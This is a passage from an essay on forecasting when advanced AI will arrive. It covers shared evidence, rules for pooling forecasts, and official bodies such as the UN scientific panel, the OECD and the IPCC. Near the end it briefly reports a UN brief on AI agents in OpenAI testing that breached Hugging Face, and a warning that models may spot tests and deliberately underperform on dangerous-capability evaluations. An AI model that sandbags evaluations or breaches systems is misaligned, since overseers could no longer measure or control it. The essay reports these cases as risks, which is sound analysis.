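| AI Futures Project and LEAP | METR's horizons, which LEAP's panel has tried to predict | A model against the median of many judgements |
| AI Futures Project and Metaculus | Public test results | A model against users' combined judgements |
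| AI Futures Project and AI Impacts | Test results and news up to December 2024 | METR's data, the method and most of the people |
| AI Futures Project and company heads | Anthropic's staff surveys and companies' revenue | Company heads see unpublished results and have money at stake |
| LEAP and Metaculus | Public data, reliance on judgement, perhaps some forecasters | LEAP chooses its panel, while anyone can join Metaculus |
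| LEAP and AI Impacts | Judgements by AI specialists | 16 months of news, and LEAP's superforecasters |
| LEAP and company heads | Companies' published results | Most of the people, and their interests |
| Metaculus and AI Impacts | Reliance on judgement, older test results | Metaculus users can update at any time |
| Metaculus and company heads | Published results and the heads' own statements | Inside knowledge and interests |
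| AI Impacts and company heads | Technical training, perhaps a few colleagues | Inside knowledge and interests |

Outsiders can also question a shared interpretation. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano examined the same acceleration and found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. A different theory like theirs is useful even without new data.

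Superforecasters differ from AI specialists in training and often in their conclusions. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The two groups were much further apart on the study's four extreme events, which included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%.

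The two groups' forecasts of faster progress were much closer, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when METR asked them to imagine that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects. This is weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, but it suggests that one convincing test result could bring the estimates of quite different forecasters closer together. If the test were faulty, it would mislead both groups.

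Forecasters can also disagree by decades and still share an error. Changing one number, which describes how the trend in METR's time horizons will bend, moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Two people could use the same data and model, choose different values for that number, and publish dates 22 years apart. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is, both dates will be too early.

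## Can the AI forecasts be combined into one?

Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the guesses run from $20 to $2,000. Their average is $70, and the right answer is $69.

Differing forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive could be pooled, which means combining several probability estimates into one by a stated rule, such as an average. Pooling worked for the bottle because all the students were guessing the same quantity and their errors largely cancelled out. But AI forecasters often estimate different events and rely on much of the same evidence, so their errors may not cancel.

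### Making the forecasts comparable

Pooling forecasts makes sense only if they are about the same event. If we averaged the probability that an AI will replace programmers and the probability that an AI will do every job, the result would not be the probability of either event.

The forecasts also have to be for the same date. Suppose one group gives a 50% chance by 2030 and another gives a 50% chance by 2060. The midpoint of those dates is 2045, but the average of the two groups' chances by 2045 may not be 50%. If they put the chance by 2045 at 90% and 20%, the average is 55%. If they put it at 60% and 10%, the average is 35%. Both pairs are consistent with the published dates, so we need to know each group's estimate for 2045.

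Finally, the probabilities must rest on the same conditions. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, and the AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. Suppose a group gives a 60% chance by some year if nobody slows AI down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. Its overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Forecasters often publish only the no-slowdown probability, so anyone pooling their forecasts has to guess the other two numbers.

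### Three forecasts and a copy

In an invented example, three groups estimate the chance of the same event by the same year, with no conditions, and get 50%, 20% and 5%. The average is 25%.

The main alternative to the average is the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1, 0.25 and about 0.053. The cube root of their product is 0.236, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%.

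The geometric mean is lower because it gives more weight to very small probabilities. If the most sceptical group had said 0.5% instead of 5%, the average would have fallen only from 25% to 23.5%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 19% to about 10%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the group has good reasons for saying 0.5%, and a drawback if the group is overconfident.

The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently than the average does. Suppose all three groups learn something that multiplies their odds by four. Their forecasts become 80%, 50% and 17%, which average 49%. But if we average the original forecasts first, which gives 25%, and then multiply the odds by four, we get 57%. With the geometric mean, the answer is 49% in either order.

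The best rule depends on what the numbers represent. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance is the average, 5.5%. The geometric mean would give 3.2%. This argument works well for rival theories, since at most one can be true, but less well for people who have each already considered all the theories and reached an overall view.

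Now a fourth group announces a forecast of 50%, which it has simply copied from the group that said 50% before.

| Pooling rule | Three forecasts | With the copy added |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 31% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 19% | 25% |
| Median | 20% | 35% |

Every rule for combining the forecasts now gives a higher number, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The median rises the most, although people often choose it because a single extreme forecast can't change it much.

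If we know about the copying, we can count the two forecasts of 50% as half a forecast each, which brings the average back to 25%. If the fourth group did some work of its own, each should get a weight between a half and one. The exact weight depends on the correlation between the two groups' errors, which nobody can yet measure for AGI. If it were 0.5, the formula for the effective number of experts would count the two groups as 1.33 experts, so each would get a weight of two-thirds and the average would be 27.5%.

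### Pushing the pooled number away from 50%

Averaging can also waste evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed.

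If both forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, which is four times as likely with the two-headed coin as with a fair one, so their combined forecast should be 4/5. The average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases.

Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. One way is to raise the odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2, and squaring them gives 4, which is a probability of 4/5.

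Satopää and colleagues showed that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share. A related paper, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), recommends averaging for forecasters who work closely together and something closer to a vote for those who have studied separate sources. The vote-like method can give a probability near 0 or 100% if most forecasters lean the same way.

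*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that extremizing has improved pooled forecasts in practice, and describes taking a geometric mean and then extremizing as one of the best methods available. But researchers can find out how far to extremize only by testing different amounts on questions with known answers, and the best amount for those questions may be wrong for AGI.

When forecasters rely on the same evidence, extremizing makes the result too confident. If all three groups in the invented example had relied on METR's data, squaring the pooled odds would turn 19% into 5% without any new reason to doubt that AGI is coming. Satopää and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the forecasts alone how much information they are based on. For example, two people who both say 2/3 may have seen the same flip or different ones.

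Extremizing away from 50% also assumes that the forecasters started near 50%. Suppose the three groups have separate evidence. If they all started at 50%, multiplying those odds by the strength of each group's evidence gives a combined probability of about 1%. If they all started at 5%, the same three forecasts give 83%, because the group at 5% found no evidence that changed its forecast and the other two found evidence that AGI is coming. The coin example has an obvious starting point because there are two coins in the basket. Forecasters have no agreed starting point for AGI, so extremizing their forecasts could push the number in the wrong direction.

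### Asking forecasters what the others will say

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a way to find out how much people rely on shared evidence. They ask each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's.

Shared evidence affects everyone's estimate, so it counts for too much in the average. It affects people's guesses about one another's estimates even more, because it is the only evidence they know the others have. The difference between the average estimate and the average guess therefore shows whether people's private evidence raises or lowers their estimates.

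Palley and Soll call their method pivoting. In its simplest form, minimal pivoting, we move people's average estimate away from their average guess of what others will say, by the difference between the two. If people say 30% on average but expect the others to say 25%, the result is 35%.

Palley's dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, describes three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts. Together, they suggest that minimal pivoting can be significantly more accurate than a plain average. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and less near 0 or 100%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction, because shared information can bias the average of even a large and skilled crowd.

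Surveys of AI researchers could easily ask respondents to guess one another's forecasts as well as give their own. Pivoting would then shift the average forecast away from the average guess, but this helps only if some people have evidence that the others lack. If everyone had read the same METR report and knew nothing else, their forecasts would match their guesses, and pivoting would leave the average unchanged even if the report was wrong. Asking for the guesses might be most useful in a survey that included staff at AI companies, who see results before anyone else does.

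### One survey, pooled in two ways

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is a good test of how much these choices matter, because two analyses used the same answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's points and then combined the curves. To combine them, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

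In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski used the median instead. He also merged the answers about all tasks with those about all occupations, giving the two sets equal weight.

| Answers used | Pooling rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the 50% date for occupations. The 2110 here is from Adamczewski's comparison.)

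The merged answers reach 80% in 2103, earlier than either set did separately, because they are combined using the median instead of the average. By 2110 the average is 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations, so averaging the merged answers would give only 65%. Around 2048 the median is lower than the average, with averaging giving about 35% and the median 20%.

The two rules give such different results because the respondents disagree so strongly. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group who thought full automation of all occupations would almost certainly not be feasible by then, and another who thought it almost certainly would be. The average falls between the two groups, where few respondents' estimates lie. The median stays close to the larger group's estimates and moves quickly to the other group's when the majority changes.

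Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better than the average. He chose it because, unlike the average, it gives the same result whether one takes the median of people's probabilities for a given year or of their years for a given probability. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for full automation to become 50% likely. Their median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers pulled the average up to about 784,000 years.

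He could not use the geometric mean of the odds, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100%. A probability of 0 means odds of 0, and multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever everyone else said. He could have replaced the extreme answers with, say, 1% and 99%, but the result would have depended heavily on the cut-off.

Adamczewski was much more confident that analysts should show the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. Someone who hears only that experts give a 20% chance by 2048 would not guess how much they disagree.

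He merged the forecasts for tasks and occupations partly because readers were picking one of the two dates. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. A single merged date makes this selection harder, though it may mix forecasts of two different events.

### Reviews and dashboards

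Epoch AI pooled forecasts of general or "transformative" AI in a review that covered ten of them. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Five of the forecasts came from mathematical models and five from people's judgement. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch AI used the average ratings as weights.

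Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their probabilities, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are right. It combined the judgements by taking the geometric mean of the odds, because each forecaster had already considered all the evidence they knew of. The pooled models gave a 50% chance by 2089, and the pooled judgements by 2045.

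The models represent very different views of how AI develops. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as nature needed to produce human intelligence, and it puts the chance of arrival by 2100 at 78%. Tom Davidson's model treats the decades of AI research so far as a series of failed attempts, estimates how likely further attempts are to succeed, and puts the chance at 20%.

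The staff disagreed about how much to trust each model. One gave Cotra's model 14% of the weight and another gave it 83%. Applying their weights to the review's probabilities gives a pooled chance by 2100 of about 33% for the first and 69% for the second. Epoch AI warns that its pooled results are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method.

The staff also based the weights only on how much they trusted each forecast, without accounting for overlap. The five models include Cotra's, and the five judgements include her personal forecast, which relies on that model. Holden Karnofsky's forecast draws on several of the models. Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results on Metaculus and elsewhere, together have 63% of the weight among the judgements. Giving overlapping forecasts less weight would have partly corrected for this.

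Epoch AI hoped to update its review, but the review still uses AI Impacts' 2022 survey and Metaculus's October 2022 forecast, which had a median of 2039. By February 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The review's pooled dates reflect opinions from before most of the recent progress in AI.

Public dashboards avoid this problem by combining live questions from forecasting websites, and at least one was still running in May 2026. But automatic updates do not make the questions comparable, so the arrival date a dashboard gives can be up to date without being a forecast of any particular event.

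80,000 Hours discusses groups of forecasters one at a time, which makes each group easier to criticise. For example, the review reports that Metaculus users' median forecast was about two years later than it had been a year earlier, and it criticises the site's definition of AGI. A reader who saw only a pooled date would not know which group had changed its forecast or why.

### What one number can hide

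There is a good mathematical reason to pool forecasts. The invented forecasts of 50%, 20% and 5% average to a pooled forecast of 25%. If the event happens, the three groups' Brier scores, where lower is better, average 0.60, while the pooled forecast scores 0.56. If it doesn't happen, the groups average 0.10 and the pooled forecast scores 0.06. Whenever forecasts differ, their average scores better than a randomly chosen forecaster would on average, even if all the forecasts rely on the same data.

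This does not make the average accurate, and the best of the three groups will still beat it. To do better than a plain average, we need to know who has been right before. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with polls of forecasters over two seasons of a tournament. The market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result, polls of forecasters working in teams beat the markets. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. AGI forecasters have no track record on AGI itself, and weighting them by how well they have predicted test scores might not help.

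The case against combining the forecasts is that forecasters may disagree because they have different ideas of how AI works. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers at the policy institute RAND say that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even when they work in the same organisation and look at the same data. They argue that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", and that governments need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. They compare this to defence planning, where governments prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

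*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists forecasts made with several methods but also gives no single date. It notes that the forecasts use somewhat different definitions of advanced AI and concludes only that they support a broad range of timelines.

A pooled forecast of 25% could mean that every forecaster thinks the chance is about 25%. It could also mean that half of them think present methods will lead to AGI and say 45%, while the other half think these methods will fail and say 5%. A government might reasonably respond differently in the two cases. In the second, a few years of results could show which half is right and move the estimate a long way, so it would make sense to look for those results early and plan for both outcomes.

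Someone who has to place a bet or calculate an expected cost needs one number, and a pooled forecast is usually better than one forecaster's opinion. But a layperson can't tell from a pooled date alone whether the experts agree, because any set of forecasts has an average, however much the forecasters disagree. Anyone who publishes a pooled date could solve this by printing the separate forecasts next to it, with the definition and conditions of each.

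## Does any official or scientific body estimate when advanced AI will arrive?

On 1 July 2026, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published a report on AI. They divided AI's possible future into short, medium and long terms, and placed self-improving AI agents in the long term. They gave no years for these stages and no probability that AI would reach them.

AI has several official bodies, so a lack of them doesn't explain why people trust AI forecasts less than asteroid forecasts. Official asteroid centres publish probabilities, but the AI bodies have put more effort into describing what could happen than into estimating when it will happen or how likely it is.

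### The UN's scientific panel

The 40 experts make up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It must report every year but can't tell governments which policies to adopt. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other help.

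The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes closest to giving a date when it discusses software tasks. The length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and the Panel writes that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" do tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

Readers can estimate what "soon" means. METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take 1.7 doublings, which is seven months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. The Panel could have published a range like this and stated the assumption behind it.

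The Panel quotes other people's dated forecasts for the economy. In one large survey, the median economist expected American productivity to be growing by about 1.2% a year around 2030, or by nearly 2% if AI progressed rapidly. The Panel is therefore willing to report a forecast with a year and a condition, at least when someone else has made it.

The Panel has since published shorter briefs. The first is about how AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control over AI, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control. A November brief, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is about what countries need to benefit from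 AI. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026).

### The safety report and the OECD's scenarios

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular review of the science. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content, though an advisory panel has one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The UK government commissioned the report, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

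The law firm Trowers & Hamlins says the report sets out "specific scenarios and forecasts". But the report synthesizes existing evidence, so a forecast in it is only as good as the work it comes from. Someone who has already read that work should not count the report's forecast as a second estimate.

One source for the report was a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four ways in which AI could develop:

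| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take people hours, though not reliably | Give detailed instructions and context, and review the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month | Set the overall direction and limits |
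| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals | Work with the AI where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible but decline to give them probabilities because they think the future of AI is too uncertain. The paper does not represent the OECD's official views.

They also interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected AI in 2030 to fit one of the two middle scenarios. Some thought AI far beyond human ability was plausible by then, while others doubted AI would match people even after decades. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes possible and had little confidence in their predictions.

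The experts therefore thought some scenarios more likely than others, but the paper gives no numbers. Hobbs and colleagues could have asked each expert to divide 100 points among the four scenarios and then printed all nine answers. An official who reads only that "progress accelerates" is plausible can't tell whether the experts would give it 2% or 30%, and might prepare very differently for each. But nine unsure people are a small basis for a number that newspapers would probably attribute to the OECD.

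An annex to the paper plots each scenario as the length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability, so in a few years people will be able to see which scenario AI has followed.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* has a similar set of five scenarios, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. An earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, warns that scenarios "are not predictions". Governments use scenarios to look for plans that would work in several futures, and such plans can be useful even if nobody knows how likely each future is.

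The UK AI Security Institute, part of the country's technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, both test AI models. Someone still has to turn their test results into a forecast, as astronomers turn an observatory's measurements into an impact probability. National academies could review the methods behind such forecasts, as the US National Research Council reviewed the guidance on earthquake studies.

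### How separate the bodies are

The UN Panel, the safety report and the OECD share people and sources, so if all three gave the same date for AGI, their agreement would not be fully independent. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN Panel and was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed. The safety report's writers advised Hobbs and colleagues, whose paper the OECD lists as a contribution to the safety report. The UN Panel also cites the safety report repeatedly.

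The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and one of the institute's staff was among the OECD's nine experts. The OECD and the UN Panel both use METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's collections of test scores.

None of this is improper. Few people know the subject well, and Hobbs and colleagues would have written a worse paper if they had avoided them. But the three bodies could easily share an error, so if all three gave the same date, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than a reader might expect from their names.

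### What the bodies would need to check one another

If three official bodies each wanted to publish a probability that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, and wanted their agreement to be informative, they could borrow most of the arrangements they need from asteroid monitoring, engineering and earthquake science.

The AI bodies would first have to agree on one event, as specific as an asteroid hitting the Earth on a particular day. They could choose a measurable one, such as the public release for sale of an AI that completes, with 80% reliability, a secret set of tasks that take professionals a month. It would be clear whether an AI had passed, even if people still argued about whether it was "general". The bodies would also have to make the same assumptions, for instance that governments do not restrict AI development.

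The AI bodies would also need the same raw data. Nobody could properly check the 1998 warning about the asteroid 1997 XF11 until Brian Marsden released his latest observations. They could set up a public archive of test results, like the Minor Planet Center's archive of observations.

However, they couldn't publish their test questions. Publishing an asteroid's position doesn't change its course, but an AI model can memorise the answers to a published test during training and then score well without being any more capable. The UN Panel notes that testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. The bodies could put the scores, the scoring rules and the times people took in the archive, and inspect one another's questions in confidence.

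Several organisations would have to supply the tests, just as many observatories tracked 2024 YR4. If an archive contained only METR's results, three bodies could use it to check one another's calculations, but any mistake in METR's tasks would affect all three results.

The bodies would also need separate methods, applied by different people. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separating teams isn't enough to make their errors independent if they all do the same job. One body could extend the trend in AI test results, another could study how much AI speeds up researchers, and a third could work from companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project has tried a similar combination, but one person chose the main numbers for all three methods.

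Each AI body would then make a first estimate without seeing the others', and all of them could send their estimates to a third party on the same day. Borzych's review of 2024 YR4 printed the figures that the asteroid centres had before their meetings. If the AI bodies' first estimates were 10%, 30% and 60%, and they published 30%, 32% and 35% after a meeting, readers who saw both sets would know that most of the agreement came from the meeting. They could then ask what had persuaded each body to change its estimate.

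Comparing results before publication would still be worthwhile, as it is for the asteroid centres. The AI bodies could agree that whenever one of them doubled or halved its estimate, the others would try to reproduce the change before it was published. They would look for the reason for any difference and publish any disagreement that remained. The committee that reformed earthquake studies also thought that experts should discuss the evidence without having to settle on one answer.

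Finally, the bodies would have to make short-term predictions that people can score, as astronomers could check the predicted position of 2024 YR4 with the Webb telescope. LEAP's panel already makes such predictions about AI, and an official body could do the same every few months.

Suppose a body predicts a range for each of 20 test results and claims that 80% of the results will fall inside their ranges. If the claim is true, 12 or fewer will fall inside only about 3% of the time. If the ranges capture only half of results, that will happen about 87% of the time. Twenty predictions would therefore usually be enough to expose serious overconfidence.

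That calculation assumes the predictions succeed or fail independently. One unexpectedly good model could beat the forecasts on ten tests in the same week, and those ten misses would be closer to one mistake than to ten. A score would be much more informative if the predictions covered several years and several kinds of task. Even then, a good score would be stronger evidence of skill at forecasting next year's test results than at forecasting when AGI will arrive.

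### Data that only the companies have

Shared data is the hardest of these arrangements to copy. Companies developed 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN Panel, and they see what their models can do before anyone else. They also largely design the safety tests of their own models. Government experts mostly receive the results that the companies choose to share, whereas asteroid centres do not depend on an interested party for their data.

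The most important missing information may be how much AI contributes to AI research. If AI makes that research much faster, advanced AI could arrive years earlier than past trends suggest. Outsiders learn about this largely from AI companies, which decide what to measure and when to publish it.

An outsider can't work out how much faster Anthropic's research has become from its statement that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI does 90% of it. The researchers save 36% of their time and can work about 1.6 times as fast. If coding had taken up 80% of their time, they could work about 3.6 times as fast. An outsider would also need to know how the researchers spend their time and how long they spend checking the AI's work.

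Staff surveys measure speed more directly, but they rely on people's impressions. Kokotajlo's forecast can change by more than two years depending on whether it uses the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported or the one that METR measured.

METR's investigation inside Anthropic was a better check than a company's own figures, but no other group could repeat it because Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version. If two groups had the same access and recorded their estimates before comparing them, the public could learn something from their agreement without seeing the confidential evidence.

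National statistical offices are another precedent, because they collect confidential figures from companies and publish only the totals. The UN Panel wants governments to update their statistical systems, and AI developers to give them more access, so that countries can measure AI's effects on jobs and productivity. A statistical office could collect figures on AI research in the same way, with one definition for every company. But there are only a few leading companies, so a published total might reveal too much about each of them, and they would probably resist unless the law required them to take part.

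Access to the companies would not remove every shared error. The UN Panel warns that AI models may recognise when someone is testing them, and could then deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. If a model did this in every test, all the bodies would underestimate those abilities.

### A panel like the one for climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate research for the world's governments. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, who had both led technology companies, called for an equivalent for AI that would make evidence-based predictions of what was coming. A UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI the following year, and the General Assembly then created one.

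The UN Panel has the same basic task as the IPCC, which is to assess research without prescribing policy. But the IPCC can draw on thousands of published studies and many separate climate-modeling groups, while AI companies keep much of the best evidence about AI private.

The IPCC also has a way of describing uncertainty that the AI bodies could adopt. Under its guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. By that guidance, evidence is most robust when there are several consistent, independent lines of it.

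Rating agreement and evidence separately is useful because experts can agree even when they have very little evidence. In early 2026, nearly all the forecasters who revised their AI timelines moved them earlier, and many of them relied on METR's tasks. Someone using the IPCC's scales might rate this as high agreement based on limited evidence. A reader who saw only the agreement rating would think the conclusion was much better supported than it was.

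The ratings depend on the authors' judgement, and the authors may not know how much forecasters have copied one another. The authors could make the evidence rating easier to check by listing the separate sets of data behind each finding. If ten forecasts all relied on the same METR data, the list would have one entry.

The IPCC has a third scale, for probabilities, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Authors generally use it only when they have enough confidence in the evidence. Evidence about when AGI will arrive is limited and agreement is low, so an AI panel that followed the IPCC's practice might well decide not to give a probability, much as Hobbs and colleagues did.

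Governments still have to plan for some date, and if official bodies don't offer one, governments will use someone else's. A panel could publish each member's own probability, along with the definition of advanced AI and the conditions it assumes, and state that these are judgements and not a scientific finding. Readers would see a range of estimates from people with no product to sell, though the estimates would still lack the kind of support that an asteroid's orbit gives to its impact probability.

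### Objections to an official forecast

Governments might try to influence an official estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and ask whether the UN Panel's findings go through a similar process. They also object that the Panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of its members' interests.

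The UN has partly answered concerns about the Panel's independence. It states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, that members serve in a personal capacity, and that they must disclose any interest that could create a conflict. But disclosure to the UN doesn't let the public judge those interests. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's practice of keeping a searchable database of its experts' declarations. They also want donors to pay into a common fund, and a firmer separation between the Panel and the UN office that runs its secretariat.

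Governments can also influence a panel by choosing its members or refusing to support it. The General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States cast one of the two votes against. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its government has more influence over the leading companies than any other government does, so a panel without American support will find it harder to get those companies' data. Several bodies with different funders would protect against pressure on any one of them, but only if they did not depend on the same few experts.

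Another objection is that committees are too slow for AI. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, AI could manage tasks twice as long by February.

The UN Panel has been faster than the IPCC. It first met in March 2026, published its preliminary report within four months, and produced its brief on the Hugging Face breach within months of the event. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that working groups report regularly, update their reports after six months, publish on urgent topics when necessary, and release preliminary drafts without waiting for final versions.

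Even six months is a long time if one new measurement can move several forecasts by a year, as METR's did in November. The asteroid centres avoid this delay by testing their methods at length but updating their results often. ESA spent about two years testing its software, which now produces new probabilities every day. An AI body could likewise spend a year reviewing a forecasting method, then publish a new result each month without meeting. It would have to meet if events made the method's assumptions false, for example if companies stopped releasing their best models.

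A panel may also make experts seem to agree more than they do. The UN Panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that this obscures the disagreements the General Assembly asked the Panel to document. Experts can also agree more easily on a vague statement. The OECD's nine experts could all accept that many outcomes were plausible, although some expected AI to surpass people and others doubted it ever would.

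Publishing each member's probability would make such a split obvious, and the panel could explain the reasons for it. Governments or employers might put pressure on experts whose names appeared beside their numbers, so the panel could publish the numbers anonymously. Readers would then have to trust the panel to check its members for conflicts of interest.

The last objection is that an official date could change what happens. If a UN body announced that AGI would probably arrive by 2030, investors might put more money into AI and governments might race to get AGI first. It would then arrive sooner, and a poor forecast could come true because people believed it. Governments might instead become alarmed and restrict AI, which would delay AGI and could make a good forecast look like a false alarm.

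Climate scientists have the same difficulty, because a warning about emissions may persuade people to reduce them. The IPCC handles it by making separate projections for different levels of emissions. In 2021 it estimated that by the end of this century the world would be about 1.4°C warmer than in the late 1800s if emissions fell very quickly, and about 2.7°C warmer on an intermediate path. It did not estimate how likely governments were to choose either path.

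An AI body could do the same, giving one probability that assumes spending on AI keeps growing and another that assumes an international slowdown. If governments then chose the slowdown, people could judge the body by the second number. A frightening forecast could still start a race, and a newspaper might print only the more alarming number. But company leaders already announce dates for AGI, often without conditions, and investors and governments hear those too.
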